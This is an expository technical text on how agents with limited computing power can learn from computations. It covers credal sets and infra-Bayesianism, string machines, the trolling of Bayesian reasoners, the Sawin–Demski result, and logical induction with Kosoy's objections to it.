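No hypothesis can describe $\Upsilon^*$ completely, but many short, partial descriptions of it are true. "Every program in this family outputs 0" may be true, and so may "Half of these programs output 1, and I cannot say which". An ordinary probability distribution can't express the second statement without adding to it, because it must assign a probability to every arrangement of the outputs, including those about which the agent has no idea.

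A credal set can leave them open. It is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions over some set of outcomes, here $\Gamma$. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its own boundary. To judge a choice, the agent uses the distribution in the set that is worst for that choice. If $f$ is the reward, the value under the credal set $\Theta$ is

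$$E_\Theta[f] = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} E_\theta[f].$$

The minimum exists because the set is closed, and adding mixtures of its members never lowers it. A set with one member gives ordinary expected reward, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes this way of choosing as a zero-sum game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the worst distribution in the credal set. The theory of agents with such beliefs is called infra-Bayesianism.

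Suppose the betting example, with its safe 0.5 and its fee of 0.05 for a run, has 100 programs, and the agent believes only that exactly 50 of them output 1. Let $W$ be the subset of $\Gamma$ where exactly 50 of the programs output 1. The credal set consists of every distribution that gives $W$ a probability of 1. It includes the uniform distribution over all arrangements of outputs with exactly 50 ones and, for each arrangement, the distribution that gives it a probability of 1.

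| | Guaranteed, one program | Guaranteed average, all 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bet unseen | 0 | 0.50 |
| Run the program, then choose | 0.45 | 0.70 |

If the agent faces one program and can't choose which, Murphy can make that program output 0. Betting unseen then earns nothing, and running the program first earns 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the safe option has the best guarantee. If the agent goes through all 100 programs, Murphy decides which ones output 1 but can't change how many do. Running each program first then earns 50 × 1 + 50 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.05 = 70, regardless of which programs output 1. (The agent can save one fee by working out the last output from the other 99.) An agent that faces only one program but picks it uniformly at random also gets the values in the right-hand column on average, if Murphy must fix the outputs before the draw.

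An ordinary Bayesian with a credence of one half in each output would also value the three choices at 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70, even for a single program it didn't pick. If the program comes up for reasons unrelated to its output, the Bayesian is right to pay for the run, and the cautious agent gives up 0.20 by not paying. But if somebody offers the bet because the program outputs 0, the Bayesian ends up with 0.45 and the cautious agent with 0.50. The worst-case rule is attractive when the agent can't rule out the second situation. It often can't with programs, because their outputs follow rules it hasn't discovered, and those rules may be related to which programs it meets.

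Kosoy counts an incomplete model $\Theta$ as true when it contains some distribution $\theta$ such that $\Upsilon^*$ looks like a random draw from $\theta$. The model in the table is true as long as 50 of the programs output 1, even if nobody can list which ones. So the agent doesn't need a hypothesis that contains the whole truth, only incomplete models that are true and informative enough to earn reward. Several different incomplete models can be true together, unlike different complete assignments. For example, "half of these programs output 1" and "programs 7 and 8 always have opposite outputs" can both be true, and an agent that accepts both can work with the distributions that belong to both credal sets. Forecasting with a collection of incomplete models and defining regret for an agent that holds them are separate problems.

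### Infradistributions and laws

A credal set either allows Murphy a distribution or forbids it. Infradistributions are more general and can make some distributions more costly to Murphy than others. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* has an example in which Murphy may choose any distribution but has to pay the agent according to its distance from the agent's best guess. Say the agent's best guess is that a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6, and Murphy can replace this with any $q$. If Murphy pays nothing for the change, betting unseen is worth 0. If Murphy pays half the distance between $q$ and 0.6, the bet is worth

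$$\min_q \left( q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|q - 0.6| \right) = 0.3,$$

with Murphy choosing $q = 0$. If Murphy pays the whole distance, the bet is worth 0.6, as it would be to an agent that trusted its guess completely. Infradistributions also have an update rule under which a plan that was best before an observation remains best after it.

What the agent observes depends on what it does, so a belief about its future needs one more layer. For a given policy, an incomplete model of the environment determines only a credal set of histories, not a single distribution. A law is a rule that gives, for each policy, the credal set of histories that may result. For a metacognitive agent, the law has to cover programs as well. In symbols,

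$$\Lambda : \Pi \to \square\,(\Gamma \times (A \times O)^{\omega}),$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of policies, $(A \times O)^\omega$ is the set of infinite histories, and $\square$ stands for the credal sets over whatever follows it. (Here $\Lambda$ is a law, no longer the set of lambda terms.) Ignoring the histories leaves the agent's belief $\Theta$ about programs.

Kosoy defines the law on programs and histories together. Stating $\Theta$ first and then how the world behaves in each counterpossible world loses nothing with ordinary probabilities, but it can lose information with credal sets. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 with probability one half each, and a lamp is either always on or always off, whatever the output. An agent that bets the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1 wins half the time in both cases. If the lamp is instead described separately for each output, it may be on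 or off given a 1, and on or off given a 0. Combining these descriptions allows Murphy to turn the lamp off whenever the output is 1 and on whenever it is 0, so the guaranteed chance of winning drops from one half to zero. The separate descriptions allow the same behaviour for each output as the original, but they omit the fact that the lamp does not depend on the program.

### Beliefs about the world inside quotation

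An agent could hold one set of hypotheses about programs and another about the world, with some connections between them. Kosoy suggests it may be more interesting to put all beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The agent then refers to a prior over worlds by naming a program that samples from it, much as a person can quote a sentence without working out what it implies.

Let $\zeta$ be such a prior. Kosoy's example is the Solomonoff prior, which treats the world as the output of a randomly chosen program, with shorter programs more probable. (She uses the unnormalized version, whose probabilities sum to less than 1 because some programs never produce output.) No ordinary program can compute these probabilities exactly, because it would have to know what every program outputs. But a program $M$ could sample from the prior if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers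 whether any two lambda terms are equivalent. Every member of $\Gamma$ is a complete table of such answers, so any $y$ in $\Gamma$ can serve as the oracle. Running $M$ with the answers in $y$ gives a probability distribution over worlds, which Kosoy calls $Z(y)$. The true table $\Upsilon^*$ gives $\zeta$ itself, while a false table gives what $\zeta$ would be if that table's answers were true.

The agent's overall belief combines $\Theta$ with $Z$. Murphy picks a distribution from $\Theta$, a table $y$ is sampled from that distribution, and the world is then sampled from $Z(y)$.

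A small case shows how this works. Suppose that today's lamp follows program A with probability 3/4 and program B with probability 1/4. That is the prior $\zeta$. The agent knows that B outputs 1 on today's number but has no idea about A. The table $y$ then gives the lamp a probability of

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,y(A) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,y(B)$$

of lighting up, which is 1/4 if A outputs 0 and 1 if A outputs 1. The bet on the lamp has a guaranteed value of only 0.25, so the agent prefers the safe 0.5. If it then runs A on today's number in its spare time and sees a 1, the guaranteed value of the bet rises to 1.

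In this example, the prior $\zeta$ stayed fixed and only the agent's belief about a computation changed, which is what Kosoy wants from the construction. The hypothesis "the world is a draw from the Solomonoff prior" has the same advantage as "the world behaves like program P". If the world is computable, it leaves the agent uncertain only about the outputs of programs, which the agent has to learn about anyway. The construction also covers other agents, as long as they are programs. Ordinary learners have trouble with other agents because each agent would have to contain a model of the other, which contains a model of the first.

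However, the difficulty now lies in finding the worst case. The agent can easily do this internally when there are two candidate programs, but with the Solomonoff prior it would have to find the worst distribution over infinitely many outputs and then the best policy against it. Whether it can do so depends on how simple the credal sets in its hypotheses are.

Kosoy also lets the agent quote beliefs about programs. The agent can then hold the hypothesis "The belief that program B computes is true" before it knows what B computes. This looks circular, because B's output depends on which counterpossible world is real, and the belief it outputs is about which one is real. Kosoy therefore considers only self-consistent distributions $\theta$: if $\theta$ determines what B outputs, then $\theta$ must be among the distributions that B's output allows. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that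 at least one such distribution exists. These distributions form a closed convex set, so the quoted belief is a credal set. An agent that accepts such a hypothesis could use it to learn about other programs faster.

### Which regularities the agent can express

A practical agent cannot search all the credal sets over $\Gamma$, so it searches a smaller class of hypotheses. That class determines which regularities among programs the agent can detect.

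Finite automata are the simplest candidates. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol determines its next state. The final state gives the result, such as "outputs 1". Automata work well for observations that arrive in sequence, but code has a nested structure. A program such as "flip (P and (Q or R))" forms a tree, with the whole expression at the root and P, Q and R at the leaves. A tree automaton starts at the leaves and assigns each node a state based on the states of the nodes directly below it. With two states, one for 0 and one for 1, it can evaluate expressions built from flips, ands and ors, however deep the nesting. No finite automaton can do this by reading the expression from left to right, because a fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of unclosed brackets.

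When the outputs of P, Q and R are unknown, a tree automaton can give them probabilities or credal sets, but it then treats two copies of the same subroutine as unrelated. For example, suppose it gives Q a probability of 1/2 of outputting 1. The program "Q and flip Q" always outputs 0, but the automaton gives it a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of outputting 1.

Both kinds of automaton may also need an enormous number of states. For example, a single automaton that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s repeats every 20 symbols has to remember the first 20 symbols, which takes more than a million states. If several automata can be used together, the check can be split among 20 of them. The first checks that symbols 1, 21, 41 and so on are all equal, the second does the same for symbols 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each needs about 60 states, so together they need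 about 1,200.

In 2023 Kosoy proposed string machines, a language for building such teams. The parts are transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read. A diagram shows which transducer's output feeds into which other transducer, and in the example each passes the string on unchanged if it satisfies the check. String machines can also read a program as a graph in which a shared subroutine appears only once, which removes the problem with "Q and flip Q". To express uncertainty, Kosoy has the automata read random bits from an extra tape in such a way that identical subroutines get related answers. (Her construction of the transducers for this case contained an error, which David Jaz Myers pointed out. She thought it could probably be repaired but had no working version.)

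Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, study the version without uncertainty. Learning algorithms for automata usually take time that grows with the number of states, so a language that gives a million-state automaton a short description would help only if the descriptions also limit running times. For a fixed machine made of finite-state transducers, and under mild conditions, they prove that the total amount its transducers read grows at most linearly with the size of the input. The total can grow much faster as transducers are added. For example, if each of 30 transducers in a row doubles what it receives, the last one writes about a billion times as much as the first one read. They show that the total stays polynomial if the number of multiplying steps along the way grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of transducers.

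They conjecture that these machines recognize only regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize, and they sketch a proof. If the conjecture is right, then on strings the machines allow shorter descriptions but have no greater power.

The diagrams gain more power from what Cataltepe and Kosoy call a meta-vertex, a component that receives a machine as input and runs it. One transducer can then build a machine for another part of the diagram to run. Cataltepe and Kosoy use this to recognize palindromes, which no finite automaton can do. For each symbol it reads, a transducer adds a small checker to the front of a chain. The checker tests whether a string begins with that symbol and, if so, removes the symbol and passes on the rest. After the transducer reads "abca", the chain checks for a, c, b and a, in that order. The meta-vertex then runs the chain on "abca"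 itself. A palindrome would pass every check, but "abca" fails the second because its second symbol is b, not c.

| | What it can express | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Patterns in strings that a fixed memory can track | May need exponentially many states |
| Tree automata | Patterns in nested expressions | The same, and copies of a subroutine count as unrelated |
| String machines without a meta-vertex | On strings, probably no more than finite automata, but with much shorter descriptions | Reading grows linearly with the input, but may grow exponentially with the number of transducers |
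| String machines with limited levels of building | Also palindromes and equality of two strings | Always halt, but a short description can still mean a long run |
| String machines with unlimited building | Anything a computer can compute | May never halt |

The number of levels, meaning how often a built machine may build another, determines where the machines fall between tractable automata and ordinary programs. Nobody has established how much machines with an intermediate number of levels can express. Cataltepe and Kosoy think it likely that machines with limited levels recognize only context-free languages, the kind that simple grammars with nested brackets can generate. That estimate seems too low, because Kosoy had already described how to test whether two strings are equal with one level of building. With two more transducers to separate the halves of a string at a marker, such a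 machine could recognize the language of all strings of the form "w, marker, w", a textbook example of a language that is not context-free.

The important measure for a learning agent is how many program runs it needs to identify the right machine. Known methods for learning automata by queries need more queries as the number of states grows. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a method where the number of queries grows with the length of the machine's description instead. String machines are a promising language for hypotheses, but until someone finds such a method, it is not known whether the agent can learn them.

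### Whether the structure ever runs out

Kosoy's intuition is that mathematics is infinitely rich, so an agent that kept learning regularities about programs would always have more interesting structure to discover and would never be left with only disconnected facts. Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the impossibility of deciding which programs halt lend some support to this, but they show only the weaker claim that some facts will always be missing. Kosoy has made three attempts to state the stronger claim as a theorem.

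All three start from a fixed class of hypotheses, such as those expressed by some kind of tree automaton. A refinement of a hypothesis $\Theta$ is a smaller credal set $\Xi \subseteq \Theta$, which rules out more. Both count as true in the sense above, that $\Upsilon^*$ looks like a random draw from one of their distributions. (Kosoy expects to make "looks like" precise with a version of Martin-Löf randomness for limited computing power, under which a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test that such an observer could apply.)

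She first tried defining mathematics as rich if every true hypothesis has a true refinement that settles at least one more bit. Mathematics certainly meets this definition, but the result is uninteresting because the agent can take any program whose output $\Theta$ leaves open and add that output to $\Theta$ as a bare fact. An agent could keep memorizing outputs this way forever without discovering any structure.

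The second attempt requires a refinement to settle infinitely many more bits. This would be a good condition for ordinary sequences of observations. In one such sequence, the bit at position $n$ depends only on how many times 2 divides $n$. All the odd positions have the same bit, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on share another, and positions 4, 12, 20 and so on share a third. A finite automaton can express each of these regularities. But if the rule that gives each group its bit is uncomputable, no automaton can express all of them together, and a learner can keep finding new ones.

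With programs, the second condition is too easy to satisfy. Kosoy gives the example of all programs of the form "if 2+2=4 then output 0, otherwise ...", with anything after "otherwise". Once the agent has memorized that 2+2=4, it can predict the outputs of infinitely many of these programs. The flip rule has the same effect, since the output of Q determines the output of every program that flips Q any number of times. In both cases the agent has memorized only one new fact and derives the other outputs using rules it already had.

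The third attempt excludes this by requiring every true hypothesis $\Theta$ to have a true refinement $\Xi$ that the agent could not reach by conditioning $\Theta$ on any finite set of observations. Kosoy allows two ways of conditioning a credal set. The agent may discard the distributions that gave an observation a probability below some threshold, or, if every distribution gave it a positive probability, update each of them by Bayes' rule. The flip rule is no longer a problem, because an agent whose $\Theta$ includes the rule can run Q once and obtain all the other outputs by conditioning. Kosoy's hypothesis $M$, that a slow program and a fast one compute the same function, could be the required kind of refinement if $\Theta$ leaves open whether the programs agree on each new input.

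Kosoy thinks it very probable that $\Upsilon^*$ meets this third condition, but she has not proved it. A proof would show that an agent limited to the chosen class of hypotheses always has more structure to find there. It would not show that the agent can find the next piece with its computing power, or that finding it would earn any reward.

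## Updating on outputs: coherence and convergence

As outputs come in, the agent has to revise its beliefs about the programs it hasn't run. Those beliefs should be coherent, meaning they don't contradict one another, and they should converge, meaning they approach the truth. Beliefs can have either property without the other.

An agent with limited computing power cannot be fully coherent at every moment. Suppose programs A and B compute the same bit by different methods, but the agent hasn't noticed, and its credence in an output of 1 is 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B. Someone who has noticed can sell the agent a bet that pays 1 if A outputs 1, for 0.60, and buy the same bet on B from it for 0.45. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 0.15 whatever the bit is. The agent can correct its credences for this pair once somebody points it out. But to be coherent at every moment, it would have to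 recognize all such pairs in advance, including those in which B is just "print 0" or "print 1", and so be logically omniscient. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) adopts the usual remedy, which is to require only that beliefs become coherent in the limit as the agent keeps thinking.

Convergence in the limit is a weak demand by itself. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that some coherent probability functions are computable in the limit, so an algorithm can produce a series of estimates that tends to the right probability. But the algorithm never reveals how close its estimates are, and the paper calls such functions "wholly unsatisfying" without guarantees at finite stages. An agent can also easily converge without guessing well. For example, it could give every statement probability 0 and change this to 1 whenever a proof turns up, which would make it eventually right about every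 theorem without having predicted any of them.

The opposite failure is less obvious. An agent's beliefs can fail to converge even if it respects the rules of logic it knows at every step and updates by Bayes' rule only on true statements.

### Trolling a Bayesian

Suppose that program P is too slow to run and the agent's credence that it outputs 1 is 0.6, as in the betting example. Another person has run many other programs, $X_1, X_2, X_3$ and so on, and knows that they all output 1. The agent gives each of them a credence of one half, independently of P and of the rest. The other person now tells the agent some true things, though not the most informative ones:

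| Statement | Case it rules out | Credence that P outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 0.60 |
| If P outputs 1, so does $X_1$ | P outputs 1 and $X_1$ outputs 0 | 0.43 |
| If P outputs 0, then $X_2$ outputs 1 | P and $X_2$ both output 0 | 0.60 |
| If P outputs 1, so does $X_3$ | P outputs 1 and $X_3$ outputs 0 | 0.43 |

The first statement removes a case that had probability 0.3, so the credence in P becomes $0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. Each statement of this kind halves the odds on P, and each of the other kind doubles them. An agent choosing between the bet and the safe 0.5 therefore changes its mind every time the other person speaks. Three statements of the first kind in a row would lower its credence from 0.60 to 0.16.

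Demski calls this trolling. If the troll had reported only that $X_1$ outputs 1, the agent's credence in P would have stayed at 0.60. If the agent learns later that $X_1$ outputs 1, the effect of the first statement disappears. For any finite set of facts, the order in which a Bayesian learns them doesn't affect its final credences. But the troll never runs out of new programs, so the agent never finishes learning the facts.

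A better prior doesn't help if it is still computable and respects the rules for "not", "and" and "or". Take any statement A that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Suppose that, given A, the agent's credence in every theorem were above one half. Its credence in every refutable statement would then be below one half, so an algorithm could separate the theorems from the refutable statements by comparing credences with one half. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can separate them. There is therefore always some theorem X in which the agent's credence, given A, is at most one half, and the troll can find it by searching through proofs. Announcing the weaker theorem "A implies X" then at least halves the odds on A. Announcing a theorem "not A implies Y", with Y chosen in the same way given "not A", raises them again. The troll can push the agent's credence in A below 1% and above 99%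 as many times as it likes, unless the agent becomes certain of A or of its negation without a proof, which is no better.

Demski's essay *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) presents a solution found by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat. The agent imagines someone drawing statements at random from a fixed distribution that gives every statement some positive weight, and redrawing whenever a statement contradicts the earlier ones by simple propositional logic. Eventually either a statement A or its negation comes up, and the agent's credence in A is the probability that it will be A. When the agent hears a theorem, it treats the theorem as the latest draw.

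A troll has limited influence over this agent's credences. While A remains compatible with everything drawn so far, it might be the next draw, so the agent's credence in A can't fall below A's weight. The credence also converges, because each new theorem only removes statements from the pool, and since the weights add up to 1, the weight removed must eventually become negligible. The limit is coherent and depends only on which theorems the agent hears, regardless of order.

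The important change is that Eisenstat's agent conditions on somebody having said "A implies X", rather than on the statement being true, as the trolled Bayesian does. This guarantees only that the agent's beliefs settle. It doesn't ensure that after a hundred outputs of 1 from some family of programs, the agent will expect the next output to be 1.

### Agents that choose their own evidence

A metacognitive agent decides for itself which programs to run, so it might seem able to troll itself. In the simplest case it can't. Say the agent itself decides to run a program that checks "if P outputs 1, so does $X_1$". It expects the check to succeed with probability 0.7, which would lower its credence in P to 3/7. With probability 0.3 the check fails, and the agent then knows that P outputs 1. On average its credence afterwards is

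$$0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.6,$$

exactly what it was before. The troll could move the agent in a chosen direction because the troll already knew the result.

This protection is incomplete because the average uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. It also fails if the agent ignores how its evidence reached it. A program that searches for theorems of the form "A implies something" returns only true implications and never a failed check. An agent that runs such a search and updates on each result as if it had picked that statement at random will come to disbelieve A. It has to condition on the fact that this search, run for this long, returned this result. The same applies to programs that other people bring to it. In the betting example, an agent that learns about a family only from somebody who gains when it bets wrongly has reason to ask why it is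 seeing these programs.

If the agent can run a program to the end, trolling is at worst a temporary problem, because the agent will learn the actual output. Trolling is more serious for programs that are too slow to run and for statements about infinitely many inputs.

### Statements about every input

No finite run can confirm that a program never halts, because the claim covers infinitely many steps. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who checks more and more instances of a true universal statement should approach certainty that it holds. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that this condition, though it sounds reasonable, has an undesirable consequence for any agent whose beliefs a computer can approximate.

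Suppose that the agent's beliefs converge to a coherent limit, and that the agent becomes certain of every true statement of the form "this program never halts on this input". Consider statements of the form "this program halts on every input".

If a program runs forever on some input, the agent becomes certain of that, so its credence that the program halts on every input goes to 0. Suppose this credence ended up above 0 for every program that does halt on every input. Then a program would halt on every input exactly when there is some positive threshold and some day after which the agent's credence always stays above that threshold. But the set of programs that halt on every input is too complex for any definition of that form, with "there is" followed by "always" and then a condition that a computer can check. So for at least one program that does halt on every input, the agent's credence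 that it does so goes to 0.

The designer has to give something up, and in practice gives up certainty about universal statements, such as Kosoy's hypothesis $M$ that a slow program and a fast one agree on every input. Even if $M$ is true and has passed a billion tests, an agent may always have to keep some doubt about it. This doubt does little harm if the agent can become ever more confident that the programs will agree on the next input it meets, which an algorithm can achieve.

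### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure whose beliefs converge, become coherent in the limit, and reflect patterns long before proofs confirm them. The paper starts from the betting argument for coherence and weakens its requirement so that an agent with limited computing power can meet it. The weaker requirement is that no quickly computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from the agent while risking only a limited amount.

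In their setup, on each day $n$ the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence, such as "program P outputs 1", of some formal language. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise, so the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ acts as the agent's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$. Meanwhile, a deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. For an agent interested in programs, this process could be a computer that runs one program after another and reports their outputs.

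A trader is a strategy that determines, for each day, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices up to that day. It must be efficient, meaning a computer can write down the strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, which nobody knows yet. So Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every world that is still plausible on day $n$. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false to sentences that respects "not", "and" and "or" and makes all the theorems published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

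A trader can profit without learning which sentences are true. Suppose neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is provable but "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 0.20 and ten of $\psi$ at 0.30, for 5 in total. Once the disjunction appears on the list of theorems, the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by at least 5. The person who exploited the agent's different credences in A and B profited in much the same way.

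### One trader worked by hand

Suppose the programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ all output 1. They are quick to write down but slow to run, and the deductive process reports the output of $P_n$ only on day $2n$. The market's prices don't yet reflect the pattern, and on each day $n$ it prices the sentence "$P_n$ outputs 1" at 0.60.

The trader holds at most one share whose outcome is still open. Whenever it has none, it buys one share of that day's sentence.

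| Day | What happens | Net worth if the open share fails | Net worth if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys $P_1$ at 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | $P_1$ pays; buys $P_2$ | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 | $P_2$ pays; buys $P_4$ | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 8 | $P_4$ pays; buys $P_8$ | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 1,024 | The tenth share pays; buys $P_{1024}$ | 3.40 | 4.40 |

The trader never risks more than 0.60 and its gains are unbounded, so it exploits this market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing the family at 0.60. A price of 0.90 can't last either, because the trader would still gain 0.10 a share. The price of "$P_n$ outputs 1" on day $n$ has to approach 1, even though the output won't be known until day $2n$.

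(To meet the continuity condition, the trader would buy a full share at any price up to, say, $1-2\varepsilon$, nothing above $1-\varepsilon$, and a fraction of a share in between.)

The limit is 1 however slow the programs are. Suppose instead that the output of $P_n$ arrives on day $2^n$. The trader buys on day 1 and collects its first five payments on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and $2^{65536}$. It still exploits the market by the definition, since its gains grow without limit. A market could therefore misprice this family for an extremely long time and still be a logical inductor.

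### How the market finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by starting with a single trader. Each day, before posting prices, the market reads the trader's strategy and searches for prices at which the strategy can't make money.

Take one sentence, and suppose the trader's strategy at price $p$ is to buy $2.8 - 4p$ shares, or sell if this number is negative. At a price of 0.7 it neither buys nor sells, so 0.7 is a safe price. (This trader could itself be a combination of two others. One thinks the sentence is worth 0.8 and buys $3(0.8-p)$ shares, and the other thinks it is worth 0.4 and buys $0.4-p$. The market's price is then an average of their opinions, weighted by how strongly each trades.)

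With many sentences, the trader's demand for one may depend on the prices of all the others. The market then uses a function that takes a list of prices, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, and it can't profit from any of these.

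Trading strategies must be continuous in the price because sentences can refer to the market's own prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its price today is below 0.50. A trader that could buy below 0.50 and sell at 0.50 or above would profit at any price. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade nothing at some price in between, and the market can set that price. The market searches by brute force for fractional prices close enough to this fixed point that the trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$, so the trader's total gain stays below 1.

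The remaining step is to combine all efficient traders into one. A computer can list them, and trader number $k$ joins on day $k$. Each comes in copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a copy with budget $b$ shrinks any trade that could take its losses beyond $b$. The copy's trades get a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the total. All the copies together can then lose at most

$$\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b}\, b = 2.$$

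If any one copy could win without limit, the combined trader would too, since the others can't lose more than 2. But the market's prices are set so that the combined trader gains less than 1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long list of theorems, nearly always by describing a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false.

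The simplest property is convergence, which means that the price of each sentence $\phi$ tends to a limit $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$. If a price kept swinging between below 0.4 and above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Convergence holds for any computable order in which the theorems arrive, so nobody can keep a logical inductor's prices swinging forever by choosing such an order. The earlier argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor because its prices don't have to change by Bayes' rule when a theorem comes in.

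The limiting prices are also coherent. Every theorem gets 1, every refutable sentence gets 0, and when two sentences exclude each other, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices, because a trader could profit from any lasting discrepancy. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a limit strictly between 0 and 1. This is true even of an undecided universal statement whose instances are all provable, so a logical inductor does not satisfy Gaifman's condition, and Sawin and Demski's theorem suggests it should not.

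The trader in the worked example enforces a property called timely learning. If a computer can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them. The property applies to the agent testing Kosoy's $M$. If the slow and fast programs always agree, the day-$n$ price of "they agree on input $n$" tends to 1 as $n$ grows, even if nobody can ever prove that they agree on all inputs.

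The prices also come to reflect relations between sentences. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possibilities for its $n$th input will add up to nearly 1 by day $n$, long before the output arrives. The agent is therefore approximately coherent at finite times, at least for regularities it could efficiently list.

When no efficient method could find a pattern in which statements are true, their prices tend to the frequency with which they are true. If the late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 0.10. If six in ten programs in the betting example output 1 with no usable pattern, the market's price for an output of 1 should reach 0.60.

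Calibration is harder to guarantee. Among the sentences that the market priced at about 0.80 on their day, the proportion that are true settles at about 0.80 if it settles at all. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a case where it may not settle. Sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on the parity of some distant digit of π. A price of 0.50 is reasonable for each sentence, yet the proportion of true sentences so far is well above 0.50 after a long true cluster and well below it after the next false one. The theorem then guarantees only that the proportion comes back close to the price infinitely often. Calibration is restored if the agent learns whether each sentence is true before it has to price the next, which an agent that has enough compute to run its programs could arrange.

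### Kosoy's objections and Demski's reply

Kosoy has four objections to logical induction as a theory of how an agent should learn from computation. One is that it evaluates an agent by its beliefs rather than its reward. She asks why an agent should care that some trader could exploit it if no such trader exists in its environment. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. Logical induction doesn't guarantee this, because a logical inductor spreads its effort over every sentence in the language, whether or not the sentence affects the agent's reward.

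She also objects that the theory provides no useful rates. The construction does limit how much a trader can win. If the combined trader gains less than 1 and the other copies lose at most 2, then the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ can never be worth more than $3 \times 2^{k+b}$. If the trader above is twentieth on the list and has a budget of 1, the limit is about 6.3 million. At 0.40 a share, the market could misprice its sentences for nearly 16 million purchases. Because the purchases fall on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the limit gives no practical guarantee.

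Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor, however it is constructed, no computable function gives the time it will take for the price of each provable sentence to come within a given distance of 1, since a computer could use such a function to decide which sentences are provable. They also show that a logical inductor would still satisfy the logical induction criterion if its prices on day 23 were replaced with nonsense, because the criterion depends only on how prices behave over the infinite run.

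Kosoy's other two objections are that logical induction ignores feasibility and doesn't improve its own learning. Only the traders have to be efficient, and the algorithm finds the market's prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Because its sequence of theorems is fixed, it also can't decide what to compute or look for a faster way to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues concede both points. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which nobody can run but which influenced practical methods, and say the algorithm doesn't "think about what to think about".

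Demski replies that logical induction models what good reasoning is. He agrees that the missing connection to reward is a weakness and would welcome a theorem that established one. But the criterion implies many properties that people had wanted for separate reasons, and he thinks this counts heavily in its favour.

That answers the complaint about feasibility, since a definition of good reasoning doesn't have to provide a practical method for achieving it. It does much less to answer the complaint about rates. A standard that permits nonsense for any finite period can't distinguish a good reasoner from a bad one at any particular time, and an agent has to act at particular times. Even so, Kosoy credits the theory with moving her away from requiring complete hypotheses and towards incomplete models, though she thinks the logic was not the important part.

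### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) keeps the market but removes the sentences and proofs, and applies the same method to an ordinary sequence of observations. Even without a complete theory, a trader can correct the market whenever prices violate a single regularity, such as that two prices should add up to 1.

Her simplest example is a sequence of bit pairs in which the second bit always repeats the first. The first bits may follow a rule too complicated for any forecaster, or no rule at all. The problem is then nonrealizable for a Bayesian with complete hypotheses, meaning that none of those hypotheses is true, and the Bayesian may never notice the repetition. A forecaster should be able to learn that the second bit copies the first without being able to predict the first.

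Kosoy states each such regularity as an incomplete model $M$, a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The forecaster starts with a list of these models, which may be infinite. After each observation it issues a probability distribution over the whole future. She proves that some forecaster has the following property for every model $M$ on the list. If the true distribution belongs to $M$, then with probability 1

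$$\lim_{n \to \infty} d_n\big(F_n, M_n\big) = 0,$$

where $F_n$ is the forecast after $n$ observations, $M_n$ is what the model allows for the future given those observations, and $d_n$ is a distance between them. If several models on the list are true, the forecast approaches all of them.

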